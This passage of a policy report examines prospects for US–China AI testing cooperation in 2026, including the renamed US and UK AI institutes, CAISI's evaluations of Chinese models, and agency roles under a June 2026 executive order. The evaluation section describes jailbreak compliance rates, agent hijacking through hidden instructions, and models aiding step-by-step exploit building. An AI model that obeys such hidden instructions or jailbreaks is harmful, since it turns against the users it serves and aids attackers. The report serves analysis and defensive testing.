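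Most likely, Mythos gave officials a reason to talk, the truce gave them meetings at which to do it, and Bessent put AI on the agenda. The reason to talk could easily outlast Trump, since models will keep getting better at hacking. The truce and Bessent's role are much less secure. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new American restrictions on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the truce. The president can dismiss Bessent at any time. Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy across the departments for eight months, is no longer chief of staff, and the White House is trying to fill the gap (The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*).

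### The limits Trump kept

On 14 September, ten days before he hosted Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate about AI "fear-mongering" (ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026)). A week later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

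Xi, standing beside him a few hours later, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) concluded in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. Its public posture also did not fully match its private work at home, where senior officials had met almost daily for months to work on possible guardrails (Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026)).

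Trump held to this position in Shenzhen in November. He opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

These statements leave room for a modest testing exchange. Trump objects to rules, but explaining how American testers run a test would place no new duty on developers. He would probably reject a shared threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release, or a promise to Beijing that American companies will submit their models for testing. But critics could present even a modest exchange to him as the first step towards such rules.

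MacCarthy and Schonander propose an exchange that would stay within these limits. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare testing protocols and ways of reducing risk, and neither side would owe the other anything in return. Chip controls, open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander accept analyst Paul Triolo's judgment that such access is now "politically radioactive" in the United States.

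In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment proposes a similar approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. The talks would not depend on trust, because American officials could judge from a detailed conversation whether the Chinese side had thought seriously about a risk, even though they could not take its assurances at face value. Sheehan admits that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is that a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

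Heritage is more suspicious. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) warns that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify are unlikely to restrain China, and he opposes any deal that would loosen controls on advanced chips. His objection is strong against a Chinese promise to hold back a dangerous model but weaker against an exchange of test methods, because the United States could learn from a good Chinese method even if China broke its other promises. American testers could also check some Chinese results by repeating the tests on open-weight models.

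Some former officials defend the dialogue on grounds that Heritage might find easier to accept. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that Washington can learn from talks where Chinese AI is going and what is failing (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This may be the argument most likely to persuade Washington's China sceptics. But Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which would give Chinese officials a good reason to reveal less.

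### How fragile is an opening made by leaders?

The argument that the dialogue is fragile rests on three premises: it depends on two leaders, no law requires it, and the last such channel ended when a new president took office. If all three are true, this dialogue could end with Trump's term in January 2029.

The record largely supports the first premise. Each step so far came at a summit or during preparations for one. Ng reported that in Shenzhen Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi. Even Harding attributes the steadier tone of US–China relations partly to both leaders' present interest in stability. The best reply is that the two countries share an interest in preventing disasters whoever leads them. A terrorist attack planned with the help of AI could hurt either one. Sheehan's approach relies on such interests. The September summit also created working groups that could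 in principle continue between summits.

Shared interests have not been enough to sustain cooperation so far. In 2025, Trump's officials let the Geneva channel lapse, even though the United States had the same interest in preventing an attack as it does now. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their rivalry makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". There is no public record of the dialogue's November round, so the working groups have not shown that they can meet without a summit to prepare for.

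No law requires the dialogue, but the same is true of most diplomacy. Presidents of both parties kept the Science and Technology Agreement in force for more than four decades without Congress ordering them to. MacCarthy and Schonander see an advantage in avoiding binding commitments. They cite the Lima statement, in which each president affirmed a policy on nuclear weapons that his country would have followed anyway, so neither side depended on the other to keep a bargain.

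This reply is more convincing for a single declaration than for regular cooperation. The science agreement probably lasted as long as it did because researchers and agencies in both countries had projects under it that they didn't want to lose. The SI Dialogue has no known testing project, so few people outside the two governments would have much to lose if it stopped.

The evidence for the third premise is a single case, and the Geneva talks were already in trouble before Biden left office. The two sides held no second round in his remaining eight months. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. They say the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society thought the American side also lacked technical expertise. Either way, the change of president ended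 a channel that was already weak. Trump's later reversal shows that a president can return to talks begun by a predecessor from the other party. But he took sixteen months to do so, and the two governments had no working channel on AI when Mythos appeared.

The argument's main weakness is its focus on 2029, because the dialogue could fail much sooner. American policy on AI has changed abruptly within Trump's term. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to both models, so Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. Officials later lifted the restriction on Fable. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this unpredictability is itself a barrier to international cooperation. A testing exchange would be especially vulnerable,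 because testers need to know in advance which models they may discuss.

Trump may nevertheless be able to protect the talks from attacks that a Democratic president could not withstand. The usual precedent is Richard Nixon, whose long record as an anti-communist made it hard for fellow Republicans to call his 1972 visit to Beijing weak. Brundage and Werner expect Trump to bargain over shared interests and worry less than his predecessors about shared values, which would make disputes over human rights less likely to block a narrow agreement on AI. They also cite Dean Ball's argument that Republicans might focus on catastrophic risks, whereas Biden's team mixed AI safety with broader social issues.

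Heritage's response gives this view some support. Harding criticises Beijing over Taiwan, Iran, espionage and detained Americans, but he calls the few results of the May summit generally useful and does not ask Trump to refuse AI talks. Nobody can know whether he would have been as patient with a Democratic president.

A Republican president does less to win over Democrats. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut told Semafor that he would be "very wary" of an AI channel with China, because he doubted that Beijing could be trusted and expected it to steal intellectual property. Other critics think Trump did too little. In another Carnegie commentary, Jeffrey Prescott wrote that the September summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" because the participants chose ceremony over action. Such criticism matters more now that the Democrats have won the midterm elections.

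Nixon's opening to China outlasted his presidency partly because Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, continued it and established full diplomatic relations in 1979. A Democratic president in 2029 could defend AI talks with China by pointing out that Trump began them. That defence would be much stronger if American and Chinese testers had by then been meeting for a year or two without a leak or a scandal. If the talks had produced only summit statements, a new president could let them lapse as easily as Trump's team let the Geneva talks lapse in 2025.

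## How the US and UK institutes turned toward security and standards

The American testers who would take part in an exchange with China work for an office that the Trump administration has renamed twice. Britain has renamed its own institute once. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from the name and described the work mainly in terms of national security. This could weaken the case for an exchange, because an office set up to protect the country from foreign AI may not have the obvious reason to compare notes with foreign testers that an office set up to find dangers in AI has.

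### What each government changed

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched Britain's institute in November 2023, at the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. According to SC Magazine UK, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called it the first state-backed organisation working on advanced AI safety for the public interest. The government promised that the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, renamed it at the Munich Security Conference and set out the changes in the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

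The American institute also dates from November 2023. Its job was to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI and gave it six tasks, listed in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

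| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Public safety and individual rights as stated aims |
| Kept | Tests for help with cyber-attacks and with chemical and biological weapons; research on dangers from the models themselves | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; voluntary guidance |
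| Added | A criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office; closer work with defence scientists and the security services | Assessments of "adversary" AI, including backdoors and foreign influence; resistance to foreign regulation of American technology; "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards |

Kyle maintained that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always done (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the promises of 2023, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society,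 was "deeply concerned" at the loss of any attention to bias. But Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both names, said it had focused on security from the start. The government had probably promised more in 2023 than the testers ever took on.

The work itself changed more in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift in priority from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and competition. Each is partly right. The centre kept its agreements with developers and its tests for dangerous abilities, but it was also newly ordered to assess adversaries' products and to win contests over standards, both of which bear directly on China.

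Staff changes are harder to trace. Britain announced a new team, and the American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, before the renaming. The administration also kept the institute out of that month's Paris summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release kept most of the office's old responsibilities, including international engagement. The final version limited the office's international work to guarding against foreign regulation and securing American dominance of standards.

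The second American renaming changed almost nothing but the name. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out six tasks in almost the same wording as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST still lists the centre's earlier work under the name CAISI.

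CAISI's safety testing of American models grew even after the administration dropped the word "safety". In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*).

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

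CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

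The gap in safeguards was much wider. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models.

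Lutnick presented the results as "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in December 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, it scored 50.5 per cent against GPT-5's 65.6. On one set of competition mathematics problems it narrowly beat GPT-5, with 93.1 per cent against 91.8. CAISI also found that Kimi's answers agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

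The third evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out in May 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The estimate uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The odds of success are then e raised to the power θ − δ, so the ratio between two models' odds is the same on every task.

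CAISI estimated these abilities from the results and converted them to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times as high. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had put its model level with American models that were only two months old.

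CAISI's single estimate of DeepSeek's lag hides much variation between benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both scored 96 per cent on a set of Princeton competition problems, but on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 and DeepSeek 44. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and different weights would produce a different lag. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked those on which DeepSeek did badly.

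Asia Society noted that administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented that month's executive order. CAISI published two more reports in July, so the pause either was short or did not cover Chinese models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It found the model's hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI also found the two models similar on its own narrow hacking tasks. On ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when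 CAISI had it work on building exploits step by step.

CAISI and UK AISI carried out the other July evaluation together. Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its parameters by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. The testers had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way in.

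The most serious weakness in this work is its comparison of safeguards. CAISI tested the American models through their developers' services, including the filters ordinary users encounter, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's recent models and ran them on its own servers. It acknowledges that tests through the Chinese companies' services could give different results, especially on safeguards. The comparison is fair for a business that wants to run a Chinese model itself, but it is a poor guide to what someone gets from the developer's own app.

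Outsiders also cannot check the private benchmarks, though CAISI has good reason to keep them private. The censorship tests look only for Communist Party narratives, not those of other governments, and they penalize answers that Chinese regulators require. China makes public AI services pass a security assessment before launch, and Carvao describes that system as deeply tied to information control.

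The technical staff have been more even-handed than Lutnick's remarks suggest. They reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks they tried worked on GLM-5.2. They also repeated some of the developers' tests to make sure they had set the models up properly.

### Assessing a rival and testing alongside it

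When CAISI assesses a rival's open-weight model, it can choose the tests and decide on its own what to publish. The developer has no right to see the test questions or to hear about a weakness before the public does.

Joint testers have to agree on much more in advance, including the tasks, the number of attempts, whether the developer's filters stay on, who sees the results, and how long to keep a dangerous finding quiet while someone fixes it. The American and British institutes have done this repeatedly. In late 2024, they jointly tested unreleased American models with the developers' cooperation. The US and UK also conducted the Kimi K3 study jointly, but to the Chinese government it would look like two Western governments assessing a Chinese product.

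Evaluations are less accurate without the developer's help. Before Kimi K3's parameters were released, the way the model was available limited the two institutes to a few tests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without it. Small differences in method also affect results, even between allies. The joint study put GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on ExploitBench, six days after CAISI had published a score of 21.4 per cent for the same model.

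Trust is the harder problem. Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable to any serious talks on testing but politically awkward as a formal counterpart, because its expertise ties it to "sometimes politicized" assessments of Chinese companies. A Chinese tester who explained a model's weakness to CAISI in private might expect Commerce Secretary Lutnick to publicize it. CAISI could reduce that fear by promising not to publish what it learned, but the promise would hold only if Lutnick were willing to keep it. Asia Society adds that American officials, including CAISI's, have so far had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers, so there are few personal relationships to rely on.

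### Does a security mandate rule out cooperation?

The new remits support a simple argument against any exchange. Security work is secret, and the American mandate treats China as a threat, so the institutes have nothing they could safely share with Chinese testers.

The claim about secrecy is only partly true. Chinese testers cannot see the classified hacking benchmark that Trump ordered in June or CAISI's private test questions. But Lutnick assigned CAISI unclassified evaluations, and it publishes a good deal about how it conducts them. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much further people get with a model's help than without it. It has also issued practices for handling incidents during training and testing, a subject close to the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up. Chinese testers can read both documents.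 They can also download Inspect, the free testing software that UK AISI built and CAISI uses, and run ExploitBench with it. Testers in both countries therefore already have access to some of the same methods, but they are not discussing how to use them.

The claim about the threat is stronger for the United States, where CAISI's instructions group Chinese models with adversaries' systems and include looking for backdoors in them. But two governments can face the same danger even if one regards the other as a threat. A criminal can use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to attack a hospital in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago. CAISI warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so better safeguards at Z.ai would not solve the problem for either country.

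Some Chinese developers already act on this danger. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The delay is short, but the company chose to test before release, which is the practice Bessent wants the two governments to discuss.

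Biology would be an easier subject for cooperation than hacking, as Asia Society suggested. A report that a model can reliably break into networks would help the two governments' hackers as well as defenders, while some biological results would reveal little. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI could tell Chinese testers how often the model answered without sharing the questions.

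A security mandate restricts what the institutes can share but doesn't rule out an exchange. It may even help a little, because it keeps them from working on bias and free speech, on which the US and Chinese governments have no common standard. The more practical obstacle is that none of CAISI's six tasks calls for working with foreign testers on a shared danger. An official who proposed a meeting with Chinese counterparts would have to justify it as a way to learn about an adversary's systems or promote American standards.

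The American list also does not explicitly mention the danger that people might lose control of an AI system, the risk Xi stressed in Shenzhen. CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the list names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That wording does not exclude loss of control, but a cautious official might think it does. Britain kept loss of control on its agenda. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and in October 2025 another minister still listed autonomous systems among the institute's concerns (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

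### Britain as a go-between

Britain has brought the United States and China together on AI safety before. Sunak invited China to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, arguing that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of its leading powers. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation. He refused, and a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology attended. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

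Even at its most welcoming, Britain included China in discussions of risk but not in testing. China was not part of the smaller group of governments that agreed on the second day to work with developers on testing models before and after release. It also stayed outside the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

Some contact continued at a lower level. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the developer safety commitments that Britain and South Korea brokered in Seoul in May 2024. UK AISI provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review whose first advisory panel included a Chinese nominee. These connections are useful, but they concern general commitments and published research. There is no public record of UK AISI and a Chinese institution running a test together.

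British policy toward China leaves some room for more cooperation. Labour came to office in 2024 promising to cooperate with China where it could, compete where it needed to and challenge where it must. In January 2026 Keir Starmer became the first British prime minister to visit Beijing in eight years. Andy Burnham, who replaced him that summer, has made AI a responsibility of the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. That gives the AI Security Institute more direct access to someone who could approve sensitive contact with Beijing.

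In a 2025 statement, Kyle said UK AISI would test models "wherever they come from", but would share the research with Britain's allies, and he called on the democratic world to keep its lead. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* gives a broader mission, which is to equip "governments" with a scientific understanding of the risks, and does not specify which governments. Ministers could therefore cite the mission to support including China, or Kyle's statement to support excluding it.

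The main limit on Britain is its dependence on American companies. They own the most capable closed models, including those of Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. In May 2026 a minister described UK AISI as one of the few labs to have engaged with all the frontier companies (Westminster Brief). That access is voluntary, so a developer that suspected UK AISI of passing information about its models to Beijing could stop cooperating. Washington could also intervene, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.

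A British go-between would therefore have to keep away from closed American models. It could still host discussions of method, or ask an American and a Chinese team to run the same public test on the same open-weight model and help them work out why their scores differed. Neither team would need to reveal a secret. Britain's partnership with CAISI makes it less than neutral, and the Kimi K3 study will not have helped. But a go-between mainly needs both sides to believe that it will understand what they tell it and keep it confidential. Britain has a strong case on technical understanding, but it is much less certain that Beijing would trust it with confidential information.

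Britain would also be of little use if Washington objected. It would be most useful if American officials wanted a technical conversation with Chinese testers but did not want to be seen inviting them to Washington.

### What the law fixes in place

No statute establishes either institute. Lutnick created CAISI by announcement, and a later commerce secretary could close it or change its tasks the same way. The instruction to treat Chinese models as an adversary's products is therefore a contingent constraint, judged by who can lift it. Lifting it would be harder politically, because a new secretary who deleted the word "adversary" would risk being accused of going soft on China and gain little in return.

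The testing has continued through a change of president and two changes of name despite its weak legal basis, and it has grown because both developers and officials found it useful. CAISI could still shrink. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

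Congress has considered giving the office a permanent basis. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have put the AI Safety Institute into law. The House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, for a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST, so some Republicans had dropped "safety" from the name before Trump returned to office. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Obernolte has continued to argue for a statutory centre. Any such bill in the present Congress must pass before 3 January 2027 or be reintroduced in the next one.

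A statute's effect on exchange with China would depend on its wording. Carvao wants Congress to define which models need testing, protect trade secrets, set deadlines and assign responsibilities that outlast an administration. Such a law would give Chinese testers a counterpart they could expect to still exist after 2029. But if Congress copied the present six tasks into law, the language about adversaries, now a secretary's choice, would become a lasting constraint. The 2024 Senate bill would have directed officials to build coalitions on AI standards with "like-minded" governments, a phrase that plainly leaves out China but does not forbid talks with it.

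Members of Congress might also add new restrictions to a statute for the office. When Congress funded science programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, it included limits on researchers who take part in certain foreign recruitment schemes. Supporters of an exchange could reasonably prefer to leave the office without a statute if the statute would forbid the exchange.

Britain's institute has no firmer legal basis than its US counterpart. In November 2024 Kyle said the government would legislate to make it independent of ministers and to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding, but no law has followed. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In September 2026 the government declined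 to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI but left open narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

In July 2026, Prime Minister Burnham broke up the technology department and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which showed how easily a British prime minister can reorganise such a body. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists this change among many others. A statute would protect UK AISI less than it would protect CAISI, because a British government with a Commons majority can usually repeal a law it dislikes. In Tsebelis's terms, Britain has fewer veto players than the United States. A prime minister could therefore quickly arrange for UK AISI to meet Chinese testers, but a successor could end the meetings just as quickly.

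## Who can test and who can commit a government

No law stops CAISI's staff from meeting Chinese testers, but the staff could promise very little. CAISI cannot declassify a result, speak for another agency or make a developer hand over a model. Most of the officials who can do those things do not test models. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and argues that China has it too.

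The gap is a separate problem from hostility. If Trump and Xi both wanted their governments to compare biological tests next month, each would need people who understand the tests, know which parts are secret, and can commit their government to act on what they learn. Neither has an office with such people, so each would have to assemble a delegation from bodies that compete for control of AI policy. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry are more fundamental, but uses the gap to explain why a summit can produce "a channel rather than a process". Leaders can also close the gap more easily than they can end a rivalry, because they can start by appointing someone.

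### The American agencies

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI; NNSA for nuclear risks; the National Security Agency (NSA) for hacking | Shanghai AI Laboratory; Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |
| Holding back a model | No agency in general; the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access through export controls | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), for services offered to the public |
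| Leading the talks | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Final decision | The president | Xi Jinping |

CAISI has the closest contact with developers, but it can only make recommendations. The Energy Department and its NNSA handle the classified nuclear tests. According to Asia Society, in mid-2026 they were the only parts of the government that had regularly tested frontier models in secret.

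NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, has both technical skill and political influence. Its director also leads the military's Cyber Command. Asia Society expects NSA to insist on a major role in deciding how and when developers release their models, but doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the early rounds of talks with China. The division between agencies that can test and agencies that can commit the government is therefore not absolute, since NSA and NNSA each have some expertise and some authority. Because of secrecy, however, the agencies best placed to judge a dangerous model and act on the result are the least able to discuss it with Beijing.

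The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House and has tried to make his office the lead agency for frontier models. Asia Society considers the office a poor fit because it deals with network defence, ransomware and state-backed hacking, while frontier models also raise biological and other risks. The State Department has an arms control bureau, but a framework designed for weapons may not suit a product that companies sell.

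Treasury leads the AI talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations that Trump gave Bessent. His staff is small, and many other agencies will want to take part. He Lifeng similarly oversees trade and finance but not the AI regulators. Both men are senior enough to reach their presidents, but neither employs the people who test models.

### Turnover and silence at CAISI

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over CAISI in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in disputes with the Pentagon and with David Sacks, the former White House AI czar.

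His successor, Chris Fall, had worked mostly in government and at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, he had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science and led the White House science office's work on national security and international affairs, which would have been useful in talks with China. He resigned after three months, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported in July. The Commerce Department did not explain his departure but told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting director.

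Burns's removal could do more lasting harm. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a director acceptable to the White House may have to come from a much smaller group. Nobody has announced a ban on former Anthropic staff, but qualified candidates now have a reason to hesitate before taking the job.

Officials reportedly ordered a pause in publication in June, and it has also lasted longer than CAISI's two July reports suggested. By 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST is still taking comments on its draft guide to measuring uplift, so the halt seems to affect results more than methods. That leaves room for the narrow exchange of practices that Bessent described. If CAISI publishes no results,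 it is also less likely to embarrass a Chinese company, but Chinese testers have less evidence of how well it applies its methods.

ABC News also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to Trump could bring more influence and money to CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Both views may be right for talks with China. CAISI's staff could speak for the government with more confidence, but Chinese testers would have more reason to suspect that politics had shaped what CAISI told them.

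Trump has since come closer to having a single lead on AI. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) added Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Neither report mentioned anyone from CAISI.

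Two weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the group was focusing on a domestic task, using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Bessent's membership connects the group to the talks, but an intelligence chief would be an awkward host for Chinese scientists.

### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409 sets out how US agencies should divide the work of examining the AI models most capable of hacking (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the order as nearly identical to the draft Trump shelved in May.

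The process begins with a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The order gave Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop it. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, Pentagon officials.

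A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these organisations, which receive the model early partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Their access may come well before the public release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

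The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult several departments and offices about the benchmark, including Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, but NSA's director is not required to consult Commerce about the threshold. Asia Society describes the security agencies as leading the benchmarking in coordination with CAISI. CAISI's testers may well do much of the work, but they have no formal say in which models count.

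Treasury has a larger role. Besides helping to develop the benchmark, it must set up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software flaws. Bessent thus has some responsibility at home for the risks he discusses with He Lifeng, so Treasury is a less arbitrary choice to lead the talks than its limited history in AI suggests.

The government still has some power over releases, even though the order rejected licensing. In June, the Commerce Department's export control officials restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. These officials work in a different office from CAISI, which is also part of the department.

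### Why a secret threshold is hard to compare

Two governments could both set their danger threshold at a score of 80 per cent but apply very different standards, because one used harder tasks or allowed more attempts. If both published their tests, experts could work out the difference. With a classified American test, Chinese experts could learn at most whether the United States considered a particular model covered, and the order does not require officials to disclose even that.

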